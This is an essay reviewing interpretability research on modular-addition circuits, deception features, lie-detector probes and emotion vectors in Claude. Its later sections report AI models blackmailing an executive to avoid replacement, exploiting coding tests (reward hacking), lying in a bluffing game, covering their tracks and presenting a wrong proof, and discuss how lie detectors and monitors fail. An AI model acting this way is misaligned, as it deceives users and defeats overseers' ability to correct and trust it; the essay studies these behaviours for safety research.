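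The main difference between these two networks was attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, and attention makes this possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers compute easily. When the researchers gradually increased attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Some seemed to use both, with different circles for each. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, so there may be other algorithms that nobody has described.

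### Perhaps one algorithm after all

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they reanalysed the original networks and trained hundreds of new ones. They grouped the neurons that used the same circle and studied each group's activity as a whole, rather than looking only at the scores. In the supposed clock network, this activity lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza algorithm. It was also strongest when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of the pizza algorithm.

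In networks that received the two numbers side by side, activity formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead of the disc. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as forms of one solution. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

The dispute may not be over. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with several different learning rules, and all of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, which is more clock-like than the original clock network. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that activity in the torus networks hardly depends on distance either, so a high score may not prove that a network adds angles. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also warns against judging a network's mechanism by how well a formula fits, because the clock formula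 explained 81% of the variance in artificial data generated with the pizza formula.

Researchers took two years to discover that what looked like two algorithms might be one, even though the networks were tiny and the researchers completely understood the task. It would be much easier to make the same mistake about a behaviour like deception, or to make the opposite mistake of seeing one mechanism where there are two.

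### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether even a single network has a unique explanation of how it works. They trained a small network, with two layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, then combine the results.

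The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to list every possible circuit, or set of connected neurons that might compute XOR. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. They tested each match by changing the neurons' activity and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms scored perfectly, each in several places in the network.

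Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should not expect one true way to divide up a network. Biologists explain an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and each level has its own mechanisms. This is a good reply to the worry that explanations at different levels disagree, but it does not resolve the XOR case. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose, and those explanations still conflicted. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network, or adopt stricter criteria. The problem may be less severe in larger networks, but nobody can list all the alternative explanations of a larger network to check.

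### What ablation and steering leave open

If researchers remove a feature labelled "deception" and the model still deceives people, the feature may nevertheless have contributed to the deception before it was removed. The model may have other ways to produce the behaviour, or later components may make up for the loss.

Language models do compensate in this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When researchers removed a head, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. This is called self-repair. Suppose a head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and other heads add an extra 2.5 points when it is removed. The score falls by only 0.5, so the experiment would understate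 the head's normal contribution by a factor of six.

One remedy is to remove the suspected backups as well. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover before the mice had to move. Evidently, each half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers can't always remove the backups in a language model, because they may not know where the backups are.

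An ablation that does change the behaviour is also hard to interpret. Like Nif, the feature may be needed for later layers to work normally without contributing anything specific to deception. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is what the part does. To establish a role, researchers have to predict what else should change when they intervene, and what should stay the same.

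If researchers steer a model by strengthening a feature and the model then deceives people, they have shown that the feature can produce deception, but not that it normally does. A driver can slow a truck by switching to a lower gear, but this does not show that drivers usually slow down that way. Otchy and colleagues similarly concluded that the brain areas they manipulated in rats and birds could influence the skills but did not seem to do so under normal conditions. The parallel is not exact, since their stimulation disrupted a skill, whereas researchers often steer a model to produce a behaviour.

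Steering a feature may therefore produce a behaviour even though ablating the feature does not stop it. The feature may be part of one of several mechanisms that can produce the behaviour, or the model may use that mechanism only when steered. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would at least need to know whether the feature is active when the model deceives people without steering.

### When one label is enough

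Even if several mechanisms produce the same behaviour, one label can be enough for some purposes. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a cash register, using Marr's three levels of analysis. At the computational level, the machine adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits and carry, or work with Roman numerals. At the implementation level, it might have gears or a chip. A customer can predict the total knowing only that the machine adds, but someone repairing it needs to know how it is built.

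Whether a shared label works depends on what people want to predict from it. "Adds modulo 59" predicts the answers of both the clock and the pizza network, but not what happens when researchers leave each network only one of its circles. The pizza network then fails completely for inputs that are certain distances apart, while the clock network's accuracy does not depend on distance.

A more abstract description of the algorithm can sometimes cover both networks and still be informative. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose one based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly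 narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though only approximately, and the answer is the candidate that all the groups share.

McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits might carry out these steps very differently. But they predict from their description that the number of groups in all of them should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number at which the sums wrap around). They confirmed this for both kinds of network and for simpler ones without attention. Klein objected to "sensorimotor integration" on the grounds that a description general enough to fit every case may explain none of them. The description of these circuits avoids that objection because it would not fit a network that needed a separate group for every number.

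Some evidence suggests that language models share algorithms as well. Hu and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which a circuit's algorithm stayed relatively constant over training and across model sizes, even when the components that carried it out changed. A label for a step in such an algorithm could therefore apply to many models, while a label for a particular component could not and would have to be checked again after further training.

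He and colleagues also apply the three levels to deception. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying and what it achieves. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how a model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they would look for the parts responsible. "Deception" describes something at the computational level, but a feature belongs to the implementation level. If a model's deceptions share only their effect on the user, no single feature is likely to detect them all. If they also share a step, such as working out the true answer and then withholding it, a label for that step could cover them all, even if the model used different features for it in different situations.

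## Do features labelled "deception" track deception?

AI researchers use the word "deception" for several different things, so whether a model's deceptions share any internal step depends partly on the definition.

### What counts as deception

We can distinguish many of the cases by asking whether the model says something it believes to be false and whether it is trying to make someone believe something false.

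| Case | Says what it believes is false? | Tries to create a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer that a faulty product is safe | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out the fault and praises the design | No | Yes |
| Bluffs about its role in a game | Yes | Yes, as the game allows |
| Plays a con artist in a story the user asked for | Only in character | No |
| Repeats a common misconception it has learned | No | No |

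*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that deception is intentional on the standard philosophical account, so a deceiver has to treat another person's false belief as a step in its own plan. A feature that tracked deception in this sense would have to reflect something about the listener's beliefs as well as whether the statement is false.

Many AI researchers prefer definitions of deception they can apply without knowing what a model intends. Park and colleagues, whom DeLeeuw and colleagues cite, define it as the systematic production of false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues also define deception by what an observer can see, as output that misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading and lacks transparency.

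von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compare a model's statements with what it says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. If it contradicts those answers, it is lying, even if someone has told it to play a flat-earther. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. But it counts role-play as lying even when it fools nobody.

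The definition of deception can change the results a great deal. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o judge answers from a small Llama model they had trained using an imperfect lie detector. GPT-4o classified 57.5% of the answers as deceptive under one set of instructions and 74% under another, which counted any attempt to make the reader believe something the context did not support. Many of the disputed answers were evasive. In one, a museum's AI told the curator that preparations for a gala were going smoothly but did not mention that a prized vase was probably a fake. A human annotator agreed with the stricter instructions in 28 of the 33 disputed cases.

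### Lying in a game

DeLeeuw and colleagues studied bluffing by adapting Secret Hitler, a party game in which players secretly belong to a Liberal or a Fascist team. Each model was cast as the Fascist leader and read an invented transcript of the game up to the sixth round, with the other players demanding to know which team it was on. The rules included a law against lying, but the incoming president could pardon anyone who broke it. The model would probably lose if it told the truth but might win if it lied.

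All 38 models tested lied at least once, as did all six that played a version with teams of snails and slugs. This shows that the models can lie in the game, but not how often they do, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lied 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials.

In Google's Gemma, the features that were inactive during most of the lies included "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". The inactivity of the last two is not surprising, since a party game is neither political speech nor news. The inactivity of "deception and manipulation" is harder to explain if the label is supposed to describe what the model is doing.

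One related feature, "secrecy in interactions", did fire reliably. This fits the transcoder study, in which features for secrecy and for obscuring information were central to deception. But a player in this game has a secret whether or not it lies. To show that the feature tracks lying, researchers would have to find that it is less active when the model admits its role.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, and none of them stopped the model from lying. Steering a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked, at least for topics. A model can avoid a topic by not using certain words, but to stop lying it has to give a different answer. The model may also have had other mechanisms for producing the lie.

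Other experiments have changed how honest a model is. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, the model claimed to have forgotten it, although it cannot do so. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty made the model answer accurately, as we would expect from the feature's label. But strengthening a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas also made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

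Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama 3.1 70B with concept vectors computed from honest and deceptive answers. The scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive but did not tell it to. Subtracting the vectors for omission lowered the average omission score from 50 to between 14 and 17 out of 100. Steering also made 86% to 97% of the answers with fabrications honest, compared with 35% for random directions. Few answers contained fabrications, but the difference is large. A model closely related to Llama 3.3 therefore has directions that affect deception, and the features labelled "deception" in Llama 3.3 may not be the right ones.

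DeLeeuw and colleagues reported better results from a test on insider trading. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and compared SAE features between answers where it made the trade and answers where it refused. Even without labels, the features visibly separated the two groups on a plot. However, this comparison doesn't isolate deception, because a model can make an illegal trade openly without deceiving anyone. In the labelled dictionary, the features that differed most included "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may have been responding to the trade itself. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe all their findings as preliminary.

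### Do different lies look alike inside the model?

Another way to find out whether deceptions have something in common is to train a detector on some kinds of lie and test it on others. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples that covered fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested them on four sets of lies from an existing benchmark. One type of probe had these AUROC scores on Gemma 2 27B, where guessing gives 0.5:

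| Lie | Probe on activations | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The SAE probes could use all 131,072 features in the dictionary and did not depend on labels, so wrong labels cannot explain the low scores. Moustafa and colleagues also trained and tested probes on the same kind of lie, reading the activations after asking the model whether it had been deceptive. These probes scored between 0.61 and 0.92 on SAE features. Information about the lies was evidently available, but what the probes learned from one kind of lie often did not carry over to another.

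Training on fabrication worked best for some tests and layers, and training on omission or exaggeration worked best for others. Training on all three types of lie together was never the best option.

On another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the score for denying dangerous knowledge was as low as 0.12, meaning the probe usually rated the lie as more honest than the truth. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a fabrication. But the probe may instead have learned something that usually accompanies lying, such as disobedience. Most lies go against safety training, which teaches models to be honest. But safety training also discourages models from sharing dangerous knowledge, so a model that lies by denying it has such knowledge is complying with its training.

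von Klinski and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of confusion. In one test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that tracks truth should prefer the correct answer, but several probes preferred the obedient one. Each of the eight existing probes they examined failed this test or one of two similar ones. Their own probe passed all three after training on examples that included answers in conflict with the instructions, so better training data can remove at least some of the confusion.

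How well a detector works also depends on whether the model was told to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly was near chance on some spontaneous lies, though many of these were subtle and a few disclosed nearly everything. Luikham found that the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception partly overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance, which suggests a shared component. But a classifier trained to distinguish instructed fabrications, instructed omissions and honest answers recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

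More varied training data may help probes detect lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used about 163,000 transcripts from 28 families of data to train probes for models with hidden goals. The probes' median AUROC was 0.94 for lies that served those goals, compared with 0.75 for an earlier method. The comparison included only lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the goal. The methods also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much the variety of data contributed.

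These results are encouraging for lie detection, but they do not show whether deception is one thing inside the model. A probe could succeed by finding something all lies share, or by combining several signals that each detect some lies. Either would be useful for monitoring a model, but only a shared signal would support giving one feature the label "deception".

### How much does an active feature prove?

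Even a feature that detects most deceptions can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that a feature fires in 90% of deceptive responses and 5% of honest ones, and that 1% of all responses are deceptive. In 10,000 responses, it would fire on 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The chance that a response is deceptive, given that the feature fires, is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

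This reverse inference is weak, but the feature still provides useful evidence. A flag raises the probability that a response is deceptive from 1% to 15%, so a company could have people review the 585 flagged responses instead of all 10,000. But anyone who treated each flag as proof of deception would be wrong about 85% of the time. For a flagged response to be as likely deceptive as honest, the feature would have to fire in only about 0.9% of honest responses.

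The false-alarm rate can also change with the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and applied it to another, with a threshold low enough to catch 99% of the lies. For a small Llama model, it also flagged about half of the honest answers. If 1% of responses were deceptive, only about 2% of the responses this detector flagged would be deceptive.

### Steering "deception" to test sincerity

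Berg and colleagues used deception features to judge whether Llama 3.3 70B was sincere when it claimed to be conscious after focusing on its own processing. In one test, they steered two to four features at a time, chosen at random from a set related to deception and role-play. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified.

Berg and colleagues reasoned that if the model's claims of experience were role-play, strengthening features for deception and role-play should have produced more of them. Since it produced fewer, they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it *denies* having experience. They do not conclude that it is conscious. The essay *claude and performative uncertainty* goes further by treating the steering as turning off "the machinery of deception" and assuming the same result would hold for Claude, although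 Berg and colleagues steered only Llama.

This argument works only if the labels describe what the features do, not just the text they respond to. The main support for this comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. The difference had the same direction in 28 of 29 categories, so the features affect accuracy in a wide range of subjects. But repeating a misconception is not lying if the model has learned it as fact, and the judge could classify an answer only as "truthful" or "deceptive", with no option for a mistake. Berg and colleagues also compared suppression only with amplification, not with the unsteered model. The gap could therefore come mostly from amplification making the answers worse, which would not show that suppression makes the model more honest.

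Amplifying the features may also have made the *topic* of deception more salient, as Anthropic suggested for the feature that made Claude refuse a risky task. If so, the model might have become more likely to describe its own claims of experience as pretence, whatever it believed. Some of its denials fit this explanation. In one, it called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it described its words as a fabrication.

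Steering that doesn't involve deception features can also change what models say about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models describe their internal states more readily after researchers remove the direction associated with refusing requests. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) computes a direction from answers that affirm consciousness and answers that deny it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) objects that such a direction captures a tendency to give one answer instead of the other. The features in Llama could also capture a tendency like this.

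Berg and colleagues considered whether suppressing the features had weakened the model's safety training, which teaches it to deny being conscious. They applied the same steering to prompts about violence, sex and other discouraged subjects and found little change. This is evidence against a general weakening, but it does not rule out an effect on the denial of consciousness in particular. A paper quoted in a comment on *claude and performative uncertainty* raises the possibility that the steering leads the model to believe it is sentient, rather than stopping it from lying about this.

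One of the study's controls counts against the idea that the denials are role-play. Berg and colleagues repeated the steering without the prompt telling the model to focus on itself. In some trials the model first wrote about Roman history or consciousness, and in others it went straight to the question. It never reported any experience, even with the deception features suppressed. If those features maintained a pretence, suppressing them should have ended it in these trials too. So if the labels are right, the model was sincere both when it denied experience in these trials and when it claimed experience after focusing on itself. The prompt would then have changed either what the model believed about itself or what experience it had to report.

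## What do the emotion vectors in Claude represent?

Emotion labels are as ambiguous as "deception". The most detailed study so far of directions with emotion labels is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examines Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It concludes that the model has "functional emotions", but does not claim that the model feels anything. The term means that internal representations of emotion concepts cause the model to behave in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion.

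### Making the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. They told Claude not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue, bodily sensations and circumstances. They then averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

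Let $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_e$ be the average for the 1,200 stories about emotion $e$. The vector for that emotion is the difference between this average and the average for the whole list:

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{e'}$$

Finally, they recorded activations on deliberately unemotional dialogues, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and removed these directions from every emotion vector.

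As with any concept vector, the existence of a "desperate" vector proves very little, because averaging the model's activations over the stories would produce a vector regardless. Sofroniew and colleagues say the same method would work for many other concepts, and they don't claim that emotions have a special status. Evidence of what the vector represents has to come from what activates it and how it affects the model.

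### What the vectors respond to

On a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. A stricter test used prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user has taken some Tylenol, feels great and asks for help getting more. When the dose went up from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user sounded just as cheerful at the higher dose, so the vector was evidently responding to the danger of the dose rather than to frightened wording.

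This supports the two weaker claims that a label can express, that the vector is active on text about an emotion and that it represents the concept. But the individual tokens where a vector is most active can still be misleading. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the method to a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that was trained to predict text but not to be an assistant. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on a token with no conceptual content of its own. Even when a document contained the vector's emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Earlier research found that language models gather the sentiment of a passage at neutral places such as punctuation marks, so this may not be a fault in the vectors. But it means that people have to read the whole passage to judge the label.

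### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues found the two axes along which their 171 emotion vectors varied most. These axes accounted for 26% and 15% of the variance. For 45 of the emotion words, they could compare the vectors' positions on these axes with people's ratings from an earlier study. The first axis correlated with valence at *r* = 0.81, and the second with arousal at *r* = 0.66. The first axis therefore shares about 66% (0.81²) of its variance with the valence ratings, and the second shares about 44% (0.66²) with the arousal ratings.

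A sceptic could say that the model just learned this arrangement from human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree, calling the result "not particularly surprising" and suspecting that a much simpler model of the emotion words might produce something similar. Hollowell's study indicates how much the words contribute. In Gemma's embeddings, before the model takes any context into account, the correlation with valence was already 0.48, but the correlation with arousal was only 0.18. Two-thirds of the way through the network, they had risen to 0.72 and 0.67. So a good part of the valence axis is already in the embeddings, while the model computes most of the arousal axis in the layers that follow. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, however, because the correlation held only with the full list of emotions and in late layers.

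The arousal axis may also depend on which model wrote the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) tested two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on stories written by each. Valence correlations peaked at 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma. Arousal correlations peaked no higher than 0.21 for either model on Apertus's stories, but above 0.4 for both on Gemma's. Claude wrote all the stories in the original study, so the vectors may partly reflect how Claude portrays emotion in fiction.

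Valence also emerged differently across the layers of the two small models. In Gemma, the correlation peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then collapsed, while in Apertus it was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose sharply. As with the networks that do modular addition, models can reach similar results in different ways.

None of this shows whether a model has anything that works like an emotion, because a system that represented only how emotion words relate to one another could have vectors arranged in the same way.

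### What steering changes

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used to rank chess players. Activities scored higher when the "blissful" vector was more active on their descriptions (*r* = 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (*r* = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's description raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference was closely related to the effect of adding it (*r* = 0.85).

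The steering in this experiment was strong, with an added vector half as long as a typical activation. At somewhat lower strengths, the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so it may have chosen activities because steering distorted its understanding of them. The effect also varied mostly with valence, which supports the labels "good" and "bad" better than "blissful" and "hostile". Even the link with valence may not be general. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's tests for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the activity of emotion vectors on preferred tasks correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently with valence (−0.14 to 0.22).

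The experiments on misconduct used much gentler steering, at 5% of the length of a typical activation or 10% at most. In one scenario, the model is an email assistant at a company and learns that it is about to be replaced. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a separate coding test, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can admit this, or it can pass by exploiting a pattern in the test lists, which is an example of reward hacking. The results at 5% were:

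| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Exploits the coding test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks of this kind, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering towards it. The rate fell from about 65% with steering away from "calm" to 10% with steering towards it.

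These effects are large and in the direction the labels suggest, and unlike some earlier steering results, they don't depend on unnaturally strong activations. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was also more active on the versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, although there were only six versions. However, the blackmail results come from an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version didn't blackmail anyone because it so often recognized the scenario as a test.

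Steering might work simply by making certain words more likely. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an explanation from Sun and colleagues, who studied refusals in other models. In their account, words typical of refusals lie in an unpleasant, low-arousal region of the model's activations, so steering towards that region makes refusals more likely. It is harder to explain the coding example this way, because steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat without any visible emotion in its reasoning. But the vector could still have favoured emotionally neutral words typical of shortcuts.

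### Where the human words fit less well

Steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate until it peaked at a strength of 2.5%, after which it declined. At 10%, the model furiously told the whole company about the affair, which gave away its leverage. This does not count as blackmail, so the measured rate fell even though the model's conduct arguably got worse. People also ruin their own plans in a rage, so the result does not refute the label. But the label gave no more reason to expect this result than a continued rise in blackmail, which would have seemed just as natural for an angry agent.

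Turning up either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant. "Desperate" and "nervous" are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, but their vectors had opposite effects. Turning up "desperate" increased blackmail, and so did turning down "nervous", which made the model sound confident and express few moral reservations. Valence and arousal alone don't capture this difference, which is a reason to keep the more specific labels.

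The bigger difficulty is that the vectors follow the emotion relevant to the text at hand, or to the text the model is about to write, rather than anyone's lasting state. A person who gets terrible news, by contrast, usually stays sad while reading something cheerful. In one set of prompts, the emotions at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those at the start of Claude's reply (*r* = 0.11), but the activity just before the reply predicted the emotion in the reply itself well (*r* = 0.87).

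The same vectors also represent the emotions of any character, so an observer cannot tell from a high activation alone whose emotion it represents. In the blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector's activation rose sharply when the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret, and only later rose during the model's own reasoning. The "guilty" vector was active while Claude wrote a monologue for a fictional AI that had developed its own goals. Sofroniew and colleagues also computed new vectors from dialogues and found one set for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other party's. It made no difference whether the speakers were a human and an AI assistant or two people with generic names.

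Claude might have a lasting emotional state that these vectors miss. To look for one, the researchers generated dialogues in which a character is assigned an emotion but hides it, discusses something neutral, writes a story or talks about somebody else's feelings. In some other dialogues, the character expresses the emotion openly. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the character's emotion from 15 options. On new examples of the same kind, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with hardly any emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that such a classifier cannot detect, or the model could retrieve the emotion from earlier text when it is relevant.

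The researchers also computed vectors from characters who were, for example, privately angry but outwardly calm. They named these "emotion deflection" vectors rather than using an obvious label like "hidden anger", because steering towards them made characters deny the emotion and had little effect on blackmail, which real anger under the surface might have increased.

### Is "functional emotion" the right name?

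The study gives good evidence that the vectors respond to text about emotions and represent emotion concepts, which are the first two of the four things a label can mean. For "desperate" and "calm", it also gives good evidence for the third, that the model uses the vectors roughly as the words imply, but the evidence on use is much weaker for most of the other 169 words. It does not follow that Claude itself is desperate, the fourth meaning, because the same vector is active when the executive is desperate. The term "functional emotion" is not meant to imply that Claude has emotions of its own, but readers can easily take it that way.

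In *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* (The Transmitter), the neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends this usage. People speak of a laptop's memory without supposing that the laptop has experiences, and "emotion" could also name a function. Rust still thinks a different word would cause less confusion, but good alternatives are hard to find. One of the essay's examples shows how the word can encourage too strong a reading. Late in a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active as Claude noticed how much of its token budget it had used, and Claude then decided to be efficient. Rust writes that the vector guided this decision, but Sofroniew and colleagues only observed the activation and the decision together and did not steer the model in this case.

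Ralph Adolphs proposed a functional account of emotion in animals, in which fear connects many kinds of threat with many kinds of response. The "desperate" vector is somewhat similar. Failed tests, a shrinking budget and the prospect of replacement all activate it, and strengthening it can lead the model to cheat or blackmail. But Adolphs was describing a state of the animal that is afraid, and this vector is not tied to any one character.

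The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross set a higher standard in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). They argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganize how the mind deals with it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see partial evidence for the first function in Claude. On the second, they object that the vectors only change what the model writes, as any other part of the context does.

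Their first argument is that human emotions have variable neural signatures, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the method could not have revealed variability. Averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single direction however much the individual cases differ. The statistical model of 148 studies showed that averaged brain activity can also distinguish emotions better than chance.

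Their second argument is better, but they overstate it when they say that the model cannot narrow its attention because its structure is fixed. The wiring is fixed, but how much each token draws on the others depends on the activations, so adding a vector could change that. Peiris reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview with emotion vectors changed how much it deliberated before destructive actions, which is some evidence of a change in how the model reaches decisions. Evidence that such changes occur together and last is still missing.

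Zare (2026) reaches a similar verdict in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, using criteria that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein developed for beliefs. The steering results show that the model uses the representations, but not that they coordinate attention, memory and action. Related emotions have similar vectors, which counts as partial coherence, but nobody has checked systematically whether the vectors stay the same when a text is reworded. Another criterion, accuracy, has no clear equivalent for emotions, because they can be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation but not true or false.

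### An emotion or a predicament?

Peiris proposes that the vectors track the situation rather than the emotion. On this view, the model represents features such as how few options are left, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations with emotion words, so a search that starts from those words will find directions that partly match these features. "Desperate" would then be an approximate name for something like "running out of options".

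Averaging over the stories mixes each emotion with the circumstances that accompany it, so it is hard to rule out that the vectors partly represent those circumstances. Every topic appeared with every emotion, which prevents the vectors from simply encoding the topic. But Claude wrote the stories and was free to add circumstances that suited the emotion. For example, one topic was finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the "desperate" version, the man who sees the ring has come to pawn his belongings because his rent cheque has bounced and his phone is cut off. In the "happy" version, he has been whistling all morning.

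Several results fit this view. In one Mythos Preview episode, the "desperate" vector rose as the model tried and failed to prove a statement. It fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. A person who believed the proof would be satisfied too, though Peiris thinks satisfaction is out of place here because the model had achieved nothing.

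In other tests on the same model, vectors for pleasant emotions led to more destructive actions and vectors for unpleasant ones led to fewer. A vector for "perfectionist", which is a personality trait and not an emotion, had the same restraining effect as "paranoid". If both make the model more careful, "careful" may be a better label than either word. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vector they had computed from examples of people concealing desperation was active when Claude tried one word after another to find one whose letters added up to a given number. Nobody seems to be hiding anything in this task, though it does involve strict constraints and repeated failure.

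A weakness of the situational view is that almost any behaviour fits some description of the situation, so the view can explain results afterwards as easily as the emotional one. The two views also overlap, because having few options left is a large part of what makes people desperate. Peiris therefore suggests looking at cases where they might predict different results. For episodes in which Mythos Preview covered its tracks, Anthropic reported active SAE features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion, but did not report readings from the emotion vectors. If those readings were flat, a monitor that relied on the vectors would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

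### Starting from a different list, or from none

SAEs provide another check because they find features without a list of emotions. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built emotion spaces from SAE features in two families of models, and valence and arousal also organized these spaces. The features predicted how people rate the emotional content of words in several languages, and steering with them changed the emotional tone of the models' output. So valence and arousal do not appear only when researchers average stories about chosen emotions. The check is not fully independent, because someone still had to decide which features concerned emotion, and the models had learned from human text.

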